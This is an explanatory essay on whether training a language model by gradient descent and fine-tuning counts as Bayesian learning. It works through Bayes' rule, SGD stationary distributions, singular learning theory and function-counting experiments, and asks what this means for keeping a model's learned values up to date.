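# Is training a language model Bayesian learning, and can fine-tuning or retraining keep its values up to date?

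## What would it mean for training to be Bayesian?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*, and developers train it to predict text. In Bayesian learning, an idea from statistics, a learner holds several hypotheses at once, gives each a probability, and changes those probabilities as evidence comes in. Training a language model is similar in that it turns evidence, in this case a great deal of text, into something that looks like knowledge. Whether training is a form of Bayesian learning depends on what one takes the hypotheses to be.

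Whether training is Bayesian matters because some proposals for aligning AI (making its behaviour fit what people want) have the system treat human values as an unknown, which it learns about through fine-tuning on new data or periodic retraining. If training departs from Bayesian learning, the usual reasons for expecting such a system to settle on the right values don't apply without further argument.

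### Bayes' rule, worked through

Suppose an assistant has to work out whether a user wants brief answers or full ones. Its designers use data from earlier users to set the probability of "brief" at 0.3 and "full" at 0.7. These are the *prior* probabilities, which each hypothesis has before the new evidence comes in. The assistant then offers two versions of an answer, and the user picks the brief one. People who want brief answers pick the brief version with probability 0.8, while people who want full answers pick it with probability 0.4, perhaps because some of them are in a hurry. These two numbers are *likelihoods*, the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true.

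Bayes' rule combines the two. Multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ P(evidence)

For "brief" the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and for "full" it is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The total is 0.52, so the *posterior* probability of "brief", its probability after the evidence, is 0.24 ÷ 0.52, or 0.46. Next time, the user picks the full version, a choice with probability 0.2 if the user wants brief answers and 0.6 if not. With the old posterior as the new prior, the probability of "brief" drops from 0.46 to 0.22. After one pick each way, it is below its starting value of 0.3 because the second pick was stronger evidence. That pick favoured "full" by three to one, while the first favoured "brief" by two to one.

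If the picks had come in the opposite order, the belief would have gone from 0.30 to 0.125 and then up to 0.22, the same final value. Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplication, so the order does not affect the result. But the example assumes that the user's wish does not change, which matters when the subject is human values. If wishes can change, the hypotheses have to describe the change, and the date of each pick becomes part of the evidence.

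Bayesian updating also counts each piece of evidence once. If the assistant ran the first pick through the rule twice, it would compute 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 against 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 and get 0.63 instead of 0.46, even though the user clicked only once. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, updating means dropping every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scaling up the rest by a common factor. Evidence the learner already has rules out nothing further, so the factor is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. Statisticians sometimes deliberately count evidence more or less than once by raising the likelihood to a power, which gives a *tempered posterior*. The 0.63 above is a tempered posterior with a power of 2.

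Another property of a Bayesian learner is *conservation of expected evidence*, which means that its expected future belief equals its present one. The learner therefore cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average. Before the first pick, the assistant could work out that it had a 0.52 chance of seeing a brief pick and ending at 0.46, and a 0.48 chance of seeing a full pick and ending at 0.125. The weighted average is 0.30, the belief it already had. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterintuitive example. A coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with even odds between the two. After five heads in a row, the probability of bias is 0.84. The expected belief after the next flip is still 0.84, even though another head is likely. A head has a probability of 0.80 and would raise the belief by about 0.06, while a tail has a probability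 of 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24, so the expected change is zero.

Conservation holds relative to the learner's own forecasts. A friend who knows that the user wants full answers can correctly predict that the assistant's belief in "brief" will tend to fall, even if the assistant is updating by Bayes' rule. Satisfying conservation doesn't prove that a learner is Bayesian, since a learner that never changes its beliefs satisfies it too. Metodiev and colleagues prove that only Bayes' rule satisfies conservation, but they assume that beliefs about whole classes of outcomes already follow Bayes' rule. Conservation is best used to show that a learner is not Bayesian, because a Bayesian learner's own forecasts can't show which way its beliefs will drift.

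A Bayesian learner also keeps its uncertainty. After two picks, the assistant favors the hypothesis that the user wants full answers but still gives the alternative a probability of 0.22. To forecast the next pick, it averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. This gives 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.4 ≈ 0.49 as the chance of a brief pick. That average is the *posterior predictive*. A learner that had settled on "full" would forecast 0.40. The difference comes from *epistemic uncertainty*, which more evidence would remove, unlike the randomness in the picks of a user whose preference is known.

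No amount of evidence can raise a prior of zero. Suppose the user wants diagrams, but the designers gave that possibility a prior of zero. Zero times any likelihood is zero, so its probability stays at zero however many text answers the user rejects. Some philosophers therefore hold that every logically possible hypothesis should get a probability above zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard objection: someone who spreads belief evenly over all possible biases of a coin must give zero probability to each exact bias, including perfect fairness, and does not seem to be making a mistake.

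Even among priors that rule nothing out, the choice of prior matters a good deal, because Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but not which one to start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that after a hundred black ravens, one consistent prior makes the next raven more likely to be black and another makes it less likely. So even a perfectly Bayesian training process could learn badly from a bad prior.

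### How developers train a language model

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers score it by the *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1. The basic method for reducing this loss is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). The training program takes a random batch of text, computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss on that batch, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. Developers mostly use refinements of SGD that work on the same principle.

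The resemblance to Bayesian learning starts with the log-loss. The sum of the losses over a document is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole document, which is the document's likelihood under those weights. Lowering the loss therefore raises the likelihood. Developers often add a penalty on large weights ("weight decay"), which acts as a bell-curve prior centred on zero, and *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses this correspondence in setting up its posterior. The weights with the lowest total loss, including the penalty, are then at the posterior's highest peak. Training may not reach that peak, however, and Bayes' rule would also keep all the other weight settings, each with its own probability.

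The first and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous corpus. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, describes training models of 7 to 32 billion weights on up to 6 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue almost any text, from a legal brief to an argument on a web forum, but it is only a rudimentary assistant.

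*Post-training* is everything done after pretraining to improve the model. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of new data. In the supervised kind, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this step as using the same next-token loss as pretraining, with only the text changed.

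*Preference optimisation* also changes the loss, training the model to give answers that people, or a stand-in for them, prefer. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 labelers ranked the model's answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their rankings. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers typically add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A later method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *LLMs as High-Dimensional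 Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives it as fitting a statistical model of people's choices, in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores.

The remaining kind of reinforcement learning replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This training can change a model a lot. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained this way, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a competition mathematics test during it.

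At first, post-training used far less computation than pretraining. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain GPT-3 (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day). For its largest InstructGPT models, it used 4.9 petaflop/s-days on supervised fine-tuning and 60 on reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the pretraining figure. Those proportions date from 2022, before reinforcement learning became a large stage of training.

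The change of loss is harder to fit into a Bayesian reading than the volume is. A token that follows other tokens is an observation, and each setting of the weights gives it some probability. A reward is a score that, on its face, has no likelihood under rival hypotheses, and pushing a model towards whatever scores best looks more like making a decision than revising a belief. In the running example, an assistant that is rewarded whenever the user picks its answer may end up offering only one length, and it would then behave the same whether the underlying belief was 0.22 or 0.02. To call this stage Bayesian, one has to say what the hypotheses are and how the reward bears on them.

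### Four things the claim can mean

In the most literal version of Bayesian training, each hypothesis is a complete setting of the network's weights. Each setting has a prior, the training data supply the likelihood, and a true Bayesian would predict by averaging the forecasts of all possible settings, weighted by their posteriors. That average is intractable for a deep network, so researchers work on approximating it. Ordinary training produces only one setting. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) contrasts this point estimate with a Bayesian network's distribution, whose width represents what the data have left open. A defender of ordinary training could still argue that if the same network were trained many times from different random starts, its final weights might be distributed like random draws from the posterior.

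A weaker version of the claim is about the *function* the network learns, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights involved but none of the outputs. Since only outputs matter to a user, one can treat the functions as the hypotheses. *Lecture notes* (2026), a course that starts from Gaussian processes, takes the same step with linear regression, where a prior over the weights implies a prior over the outputs, which one can update directly on the training data. For a language model, the claim would be that the probability of training producing a given function is about equal to that function's posterior probability.

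The claim about reading concerns how a trained model processes its input. The model's weights stay fixed, but its predictions change as the text goes on, which researchers call *in-context learning*. Türkoğlu notes that GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when its input included worked examples. The Bayesian claim is that the model treats the text so far as evidence about what sort of document it is reading, and that its next-token probabilities match the posterior predictive.

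The last version of the claim is about character. A model trained on novels, interviews and forum threads can simulate many *personas*, characters with their own traits and values. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training acts as evidence about which persona the assistant is, with each example raising the probability of personas that would have answered that way and lowering the probability of the others. This version is the most directly related to an AI's values, because each hypothesis is a character with its own values.

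Only one of these claims implies another. If the weights are distributed according to the right posterior, so are the functions they compute. The reverse fails, because training could find each function as often as it should while favouring, say, the versions with small weights. A toy version of the brief-or-full example shows how easily one claim can otherwise be true without another.

A network could be trained on records of picks from a large crowd of users, 30% of whom want brief answers. Among those who picked a brief answer and then a full one, 49% would pick a brief one next. The forecast with the lowest log-loss is therefore 0.49, which is also the posterior predictive worked out earlier. Any training method that gets the loss low enough will produce that forecast, whether or not the method is Bayesian. A network can thus make the same predictions as a Bayesian even though its training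 produced a single setting of the weights and kept no uncertainty about them. In controlled tests by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026), small language models matched the exact Bayesian predictions very closely. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, cites this result but cautions that such agreement does not show that gradient training performs Bayesian updating over the weights.

Training can also be Bayesian even if the network doesn't use all the evidence when it reads a sequence. Suppose a network's input holds only the most recent pick. A statistician could compute the exact posterior over its weights from the same records, which would make its training Bayesian by construction. But after "brief, then full" the network would forecast 0.45, because it has no access to the first pick and can't use that evidence.

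An assistant can follow Bayes' rule when it reads even if training did not update its character that way. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant five times on the same ten conversations, and its character shifts as much as it would have after fifty different conversations. The training has counted each conversation five times, though the repeats add no new evidence. The same assistant might still weigh the evidence in any document a user gives it exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

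## Does gradient descent sample from the Bayesian posterior?

Taken literally, the claim that gradient descent samples from the posterior is about many training runs. Each run ends at a single setting of the weights, and the settings differ between runs because the starting weights and batches are random. The claim holds if SGD works as a *sampler*, ending at each setting about as often as that setting's posterior probability implies.

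Even a perfect sampler would give a developer only one draw from the posterior per run. In the assistant example, the posterior for "brief" was 0.22 after two picks, so a run would produce an assistant committed to "brief" 22% of the time and one committed to "full" 78% of the time. The average forecast of many such assistants would be 0.49, which is the Bayesian forecast, but no single assistant would make that forecast.

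### The learning rate sets the spread

The *learning rate* scales every step of SGD. Developers usually lower it during training so that the weights settle. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out what happens if the learning rate stays constant. The weights first move towards a minimum of the loss, then keep jittering around it because every batch gives a slightly different direction of descent. Over time, the weights come to follow a fixed *stationary distribution*, whose width depends on settings that the developer controls.

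A single weight is enough to see how this works. Let θ be its distance from the minimum and let the average loss be aθ²/2, where a is the curvature. The slope at θ is then aθ. A batch of S examples measures that slope with some error, which has variance c/S if the slopes from individual examples have variance c. With learning rate ε, one step of SGD is

θ_new = (1 − εa)θ − ε × error

The step pulls the weight towards the minimum and adds fresh noise, so the variance V of the weight changes as

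V_new = (1 − εa)²V + ε²c/S

The jitter has settled when V_new equals V. Dropping a term that is tiny when the steps are small, this gives

V ≈ εc / (2Sa)

With N examples and a prior too weak to matter, the posterior is proportional to exp(−Naθ²/2), a bell curve with variance 1/(Na). The two variances are equal when ε = 2S/(Nc), which does not depend on the curvature a.

With a million examples, batches of 100 and a noise of 1, the matching learning rate is 0.0002. At a learning rate of 0.01, a common default, the variance is 50 times too large. The distribution is then a tempered posterior with a power of 1/50, in which a million examples count only as much as 20,000 would.

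The formula for V does not contain N. Doubling the amount of data of the same kind halves a Bayesian learner's variance. With SGD at a constant learning rate, the extra data improves the location of the centre but leaves the spread around it unchanged. If the developer instead lowers the rate to zero, the spread around the minimum also shrinks to zero, whether the model trained on a thousand examples or a billion. In both cases the spread reflects the training schedule more than the amount of evidence, which matters for any plan to keep a model up to date.

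When a model has many weights, they all have to share one learning rate. Mandt and colleagues show that the best shared rate, measured by KL divergence from the posterior, depends on the average noise. If one weight has a noise of 0.5 and another has 1.5, the best rate is still 0.0002, but the variance is half what it should be for the first weight and 1.5 times what it should be for the second. Under the paper's assumptions, SGD samples from the exact posterior if each direction has its own rate, inversely proportional to its noise. But the full correction requires a noise estimate for every pair of weights, and a model with 7 billion weights has 49 billion billion pairs.

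*Momentum*, a common technique that carries part of each step over into the next, also raises the temperature. Carrying over 90% makes the variance ten times larger at the same learning rate.

These results rest on four assumptions. The batch noise has to follow a bell curve, and its size has to be the same everywhere near the minimum. The steps have to be small enough to treat as continuous motion. The loss has to be a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, where the loss is such a bowl, the measured spread closely matched the formula. That match may not carry over to neural networks, because their loss does not have this simple shape.

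### Why a network's minima are not bowls

A very small network might have two weights, u and w, and multiply its input by u and then by w. If the best fit has uw = 1, the weights could be u = 1 and w = 1, u = 2 and w = 0.5, or u = 10 and w = 0.1. These all give the same outputs and therefore the same loss, so the minimum is a curve instead of a point. Along that curve, the loss has curvature a = 0, so the posterior variance 1/(Na) becomes infinite. Large networks have many such flat directions.

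*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with flat directions by measuring volume instead of curvature. The volume is that of all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within some tolerance of the loss at the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to a power λ, called the *local learning coefficient*. In a quadratic bowl with d weights, λ is d/2, and flat directions make it smaller. The two-weight network above has λ = 1/2, whereas a bowl with two weights has λ = 1. A low λ means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

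The posterior favours such regions because they have more volume. With n examples, only settings whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep a reasonable share of the likelihood, and their volume is about n^(−λ). Multiplying that volume by the likelihood at the minimum, exp(−nL), and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's *free energy*:

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability. The Bayesian information criterion, an older formula for choosing between models, uses d/2 instead of λ. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) explains that this formula requires every weight to affect the output, a condition that neural networks don't meet.

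Suppose the assistant learns from a log of picks, and training could arrive at either of two solutions. The simple one, with λ = 50, gives everyone full answers. The more complex one, with λ = 100, gives brief answers to people on phones, and its average loss on the log is lower by 0.001. At 500,000 examples, the simple solution's worse fit raises its free energy by 500 relative to the complex one, but its lower complexity reduces it by 50 × ln 500,000 ≈ 656. Its free energy is therefore lower by 156, and because free energy is on a logarithmic scale, the odds in its favour are e^156 to 1. At a million examples, the difference in fit grows to 1,000 but the difference in complexity grows only to 691, so the complex solution has the lower free energy, by 309.

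The switch comes at about 671,000 examples. Around that point, roughly 11,000 more examples move the odds from 150 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 150 to 1 against it. A perfectly Bayesian learner can therefore act on a crude picture of what people want through more than half a million examples and then change quite suddenly. A higher temperature delays the switch. For a learner that is 50 times too hot, n/50 replaces n in the formula, and the simple solution stays ahead until about 34 million examples.

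This comparison assumes the learner can get from one solution to the other. Bayes' rule reweights all the settings at once, however far apart they are, while SGD has to move between them in small steps.

### A tempered posterior with obstacles

Hennick and De Baerdemacker include that travel in their theory by treating late training as diffusion through a porous material. Randomly moving particles spread in proportion to the square root of time in open space, but more slowly in clay, because they can only move through its channels. Hennick and De Baerdemacker report that weights late in training also move more slowly than they would by free diffusion. In their model, λ measures how much low-loss volume a region has, and a second quantity, the *spectral dimension*, measures how quickly SGD spreads through it.

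From this they derive that, within a region, SGD settles into a distribution proportional to exp(−L/D), where D is a diffusion coefficient. The posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nL), so the SGD distribution is a tempered version of it. But D depends on λ and on the spectral dimension, which can both differ between regions, so no single temperature converts the SGD distribution into the posterior. SGD ends up in some regions more often than their posterior probability implies because it can't easily reach the alternatives.

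The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, and a λ that is roughly constant within each region. It also assumes that a steady state exists. In the abstract of the version presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) limit the claim to "vanilla" SGD and qualify the steady state with "if it exists".

They tested how the weights move in many small networks that classify handwritten digits, three image models, and three language models trained on simple stories, the largest with 33 million weights. For the language models, they resumed training for 1,000 steps, and the slow-diffusion formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how far the weights moved. This supports the diffusion model, but a distribution can spread slowly without resembling a posterior.

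Hennick and De Baerdemacker's comparison with the posterior itself is much smaller. It used a toy problem with 512 points in two interlocking crescents, and networks with fewer than 5,000 weights. They trained the network from 500 random starts, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior. SGD ended up in one cluster too often, but after tempering the shares almost matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

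This agreement is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the theory's free length scale by checking how well the predicted SGD distribution fitted the observed one. Second, they approximated the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which adds extra noise to SGD, and started it from the best solutions SGD had found. A sampler started there is unlikely to discover a region that SGD never reaches. The test is decent evidence that SGD and the posterior agree locally, after allowing for temperature, but it provides little evidence about the posterior as a whole.

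### Infinitely far apart

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reach a conclusion much less favorable to the Bayesian view from the same flat directions. They start with the two-weight network. If gradient descent uses all the data at every step, u² − w² keeps its starting value throughout training. With random batches, it decays to zero. The batch noise moves the product uw up and down but doesn't push the weights randomly along the curve of equivalent settings. Instead, a steady drift carries them to the point on that curve where u and w have the same size.

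So SGD ends up on the line u = w, whereas the posterior spreads over the whole plane. Because a line has no area, the posterior gives it zero probability, while SGD gives zero probability to everything off the line. KL divergence is infinite whenever one distribution puts probability where the other has none, so here it is infinite in both directions. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD is likely to fail to approximate the posterior. Their exact solution covers only a minimal linear model, but the symmetry behind it is widespread and also occurs in the attention layers of transformers, the type of network used in language models.

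The result also exposes a weak step in *Almost Bayesian*. To get a tempered posterior, Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace the noise in every direction with a single number. They justify this by showing that the error is small when the learning rate is small. But a small learning rate makes all the noise small, so the error would shrink even if some directions had far more noise than others, or if one had none, which is the case that Ziyin and colleagues' argument depends on.

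The infinite divergence is less serious than it sounds, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, a user could not distinguish u = w = 1 from u = 2, w = 0.5. If SGD differed from the posterior only in which of these equivalent settings it reached, the functions it learned would still follow the Bayesian posterior, even though the weights did not.

SGD doesn't quite sample this small model's functions from the posterior either, though it can come close at low learning rates. Ziyin and colleagues give a formula for the most likely value of uw at low rates. For data with a true slope of 1 and noise of variance 1, this value is about 1 − 3T, where T is the learning rate divided by the batch size. With a rate of 0.01 and batches of 100, it falls short of the true slope by 0.0003. A posterior based on a million examples would have a standard deviation of about 0.001,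 so the bias hardly matters. With a rate of 0.1 and batches of 10, the shortfall is 0.03, or thirty posterior standard deviations. Above a critical T, which is one third for these data, the weights collapse to zero and the network learns nothing.

### Counting functions

For larger networks nobody has such formulas, but one can train a network many times and count how often each function results. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) did this on a large scale in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They defined a function by the labels it gives to a small set of test items, usually 100. In their main experiment, they trained the network on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. With two possible labels for each of 100 test images, there are about 10^30 possible functions, and the network was flexible enough to learn any of them while still fitting all the training data.

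To estimate how often SGD finds each function, the researchers trained the network up to a million times from different random weights. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified every training image correctly, then recorded its labels on the test images.

A function's Bayesian posterior probability is its frequency among randomly initialised networks that fit the training data perfectly. Measuring this frequency by drawing random networks would take far too long, because almost none of them fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues instead used a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that one can update on data with ordinary algebra. A randomly initialised network with infinitely wide layers is exactly equivalent to a Gaussian process, and their networks, with 1,024 units per layer, were wide enough for a fair approximation.

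The two sets of frequencies were very similar. In a million samples from each method, 913 functions appeared in both sets, making up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Out of 10^30 possible functions, a few tens accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and their two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar patterns with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data. The pattern also held for Adam, the refinement of SGD that most language model developers use, and for three other optimisers.

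Their explanation is that, among the functions that fit the training data, some take up hundreds of orders of magnitude more of weight space than others. A function with a huge volume will probably also have a huge *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which training leads to it. Which function training finds then depends much more on the sizes of the basins than on the details of the optimiser. This explanation doesn't require SGD to reach a steady state, which matters because most of these runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data.

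Functions with large volumes tend to be simple. Mingard and colleagues draw on a theorem from information theory. It implies that, if random weights produce some functions more often than others, the probability of a function falls exponentially with its complexity, meaning the length of the shortest program that computes it. This *simplicity bias* would explain why a network that could memorise random labels still learns something sensible from real ones. But a preference for simple functions helps only if the truth is simple in the same sense, and in the phone example the complex solution was closer to what people wanted.

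### How much agreement is there?

An error of a factor of ten would be large in a belief, even though it is small on a scale that covers 30 orders of magnitude. For the assistant, a posterior of 0.22 for "brief" corresponds to odds of 0.28 to 1. Multiplying those odds by ten would raise the probability to 0.74, and dividing them by ten would lower it to 0.03. A process with errors of that size would find the plausible functions and avoid the absurd ones, but its probabilities would be unreliable.

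The optimiser's settings also affect the result. When the researchers trained with Adam, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32 and 2.67% with batches of 512, although the Bayesian posterior in these experiments doesn't depend on batch size. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is reasonable if the question is why networks generalise at all, but the differences probably matter more to someone who wants two training runs on the same evidence to lead to the same conclusion.

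Some of the comparisons are also less direct than the main one. The researchers could not sample the Gaussian process posterior directly for the loss that language models use, so for most comparisons they estimated its probabilities with a further approximation. On the film reviews, the study's only text data, the estimates were so low that the researchers multiplied them all by about 115,000 to make the total plausible. They defend this by pointing to a more direct comparison with another loss, which still showed probabilities of similar size. That comparison used only 2,200 training runs, and the functions found by both methods covered 77% of the runs and 54% of the Bayesian samples.

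The agreement depends on the amount of training data and how accurately it is labelled. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, only about 40% of the runs with one of the optimisers ended at functions that appeared in the Bayesian sample. Another experiment replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Training still found the functions that made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at functions that appeared in the Bayesian sample. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Bayesian ones.

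This is a problem for learning about values, because evidence about what people want is noisy. In the assistant example, one in five users who wanted brief answers picked the full version. Mingard and colleagues think noise makes the differences in volume less extreme, so the optimiser's quirks have more influence on the outcome. If they are right, SGD matches the Bayesian posterior least closely when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when a good posterior would be most useful.

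Another dispute is about the word "Bayesian", which isn't needed to state the main finding. SGD finds a given function about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit all the training labels. In that procedure, the labels only rule out functions that miss at least one of them, and the remaining functions keep their prior odds against each other. The experiments therefore mainly show that training preserves the preferences built into a randomly initialised network. That is a substantial finding about the prior, but a weaker test of whether SGD weighs evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

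The finding also depends on random initial weights. If every run began with all the weights at zero, runs would not spread over the functions in proportion to their volume. In the model that Ziyin and colleagues solved, weights that start at zero stay there. Mingard and colleagues cite work showing that some deep networks lose their simplicity bias when the initial weights are too large, and they suspect that SGD may then match the posterior less closely. Fine-tuning runs all start from the same pretrained weights, so any prior fine-tuning has must come from pretraining, and a result about random initial weights doesn't carry over to it.

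### Would the true posterior be any better?

The posterior is a good standard for judging SGD only if its prior is good, and the usual prior over weights, a bell curve around zero, is chosen mostly for convenience. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found larger differences between trained networks and Bayesian ones than the Gaussian process studies had. Their paper, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reports that averaging over samples from the posterior of networks of ordinary width gave worse predictions than a single network trained with SGD. Predictions improved when the group made the posterior "cold" by raising it to a power greater than 1, which counts every example more than once.

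This *cold posterior effect* is a problem for the Bayesian view, because a learner with the right prior and likelihood shouldn't gain anything from counting its evidence twice. The cause could be the prior, the likelihood or the sampling method. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to try to rule out the sampling method. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as a ball rolling over the loss surface, gives the ball random kicks, and computes each slope from the entire dataset. It takes far too much computation for routine use, but its samples match the posterior much more closely than those from methods that use small batches.

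With this sampler, the cold posterior effect largely disappeared, and the Bayesian average beat ordinary training on standard tests. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to *data augmentation*, which adds flipped or cropped copies of the training images. This explanation is plausible because it is unclear how many pieces of evidence a photograph and its mirror image should count as. A similar problem arises when a developer fine-tunes a model on ten paraphrases of one complaint.

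The study also found that when the test images were corrupted or came from a different source, the Bayesian networks did surprisingly badly, often worse than networks trained in the ordinary way. A model that has to learn people's values will also meet situations unlike its training data, and in those situations an exact posterior under a poorly chosen prior could do worse than SGD.

### What this leaves open for language models

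Developers train language models in ways that these theories mostly exclude. They generally use Adam, which divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Near a minimum, where the gradients are mostly noise, that size is about the square root of the noise variance. In Mandt and colleagues' analysis, the best such scaling divides by the noise variance itself. If one weight has 100 times the noise variance of another, plain SGD makes the first weight's variance 100 times too large relative to the second's. Dividing by the square root only cuts that factor to ten. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that their theory is incomplete for Adam. In their tests on handwritten digits, λ correlated strongly with how far SGD had moved the weights, but not with how far Adam had.

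The learning rate also falls during training, so the stationary distribution keeps changing. Even if it stayed fixed, the weights may not reach it. In the one-weight model, the effect of the starting point takes about 1/(εa) steps to fade. At the matching rate of 0.0002, a direction with a curvature of 1 takes 5,000 steps, which is half a pass through a million examples in batches of 100. A flatter direction with a curvature of 0.001 takes 5 million steps, or 500 passes. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once, so in the flat directions their final weights may depend more on the starting point than on any stationary distribution.

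The function-counting experiments don't depend on a steady state, so their results are more likely to apply to language models, but nobody can repeat them at scale. Mingard and colleagues point out that doubling the number of test items roughly squares the number of training runs required. They needed up to a million runs to compare labels on 100 images. A language model's function covers every possible text, and its developers may be able to afford only one full training run.

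The definition of the posterior would also have to change for a language model. Mingard and colleagues could discard any function that made a mistake on the training data, because a network can label 10,000 images perfectly. Nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty, so every sensible function makes mistakes, and one that made none would have memorised its corpus. A Bayesian comparison would therefore have to weight functions by the size of their errors. SGD and the posterior agreed least in the experiment with random labels, which comes closest to that situation.

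## What changes when a model sees a huge corpus only once?

SGD may sample the posterior poorly, but that might not matter for a language model. In practice, people average over a posterior because the average predicts new data well. Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, argues that ordinary training already optimizes predictions on new data when no example repeats. If so, Bayesian methods should not reduce overfitting or improve *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives many answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are correct.

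### The single-pass argument

Aitchison starts by explaining how ordinary training overfits. Suppose a log holds one pick from each of 1,000 users, and a flexible network can tell the users apart. If the network trains on this log repeatedly, it can reach a loss of zero by giving every recorded pick a probability of 1. But the picks are noisy, so if the same users picked again, many of these forecasts would be wrong.

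The goal is a low *test loss*, the average log-loss on fresh data from the true source. Nobody knows the true source, so the test loss can't be computed directly. But a Bayesian can use the posterior to calculate the expected test loss of any forecast, then choose the forecast that minimises it. With log-loss, that forecast is always the posterior predictive, such as the 0.49 in the running example.

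When a model sees each piece of text only once, every batch is fresh data from the true source. The loss on that batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the test loss, meaning it is correct on average, and so is the slope that SGD follows. With small enough steps, SGD should settle in a minimum of the test loss, though perhaps only a local one. The Bayesian average minimises the expected value of that loss, so Aitchison sees no good reason to expect it to do better than SGD on overfitting or calibration.

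The argument requires that, given the true source, each new example is independent of the current weights. A second pass over the corpus breaks this condition because the weights have already adapted to every example, so the loss on an old example tends to be lower than on a new one. Text that the model wrote also breaks the condition, because it depends on the weights.

The "source" here is whatever produces the corpus. If a thousand websites carry the same opinion column, the copies are fair samples of the web, and a model that predicts the web well should give the column's wording a high probability. As evidence of what people value, though, the thousand copies may be little better than one. Single-pass training protects a model from overfitting to its corpus, but the corpus can still misrepresent people's values.

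Two learners with the same target can also end up at different distances from it. SGD takes one step per batch and may still be far from the minimum when the corpus ends, especially in directions where the loss changes little.

### Adding up the losses

The *prequential identity* can be used to measure that shortfall. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", and *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) credits the approach to the statistician Philip Dawid. The learner forecasts each example, sees it, is scored by log-loss, and updates before moving on to the next.

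In the running example, the assistant gives the first, brief pick a probability of 0.52 and pays a loss of 0.65. Its updated belief gives the second, full pick a probability of 0.42, which costs another 0.88. The total is 1.53. One can also compute the probability of both picks directly from the prior: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.216. The negative logarithm of 0.216 is again 1.53. For any dataset,

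sum of a Bayesian's log-losses = −log P(whole dataset)

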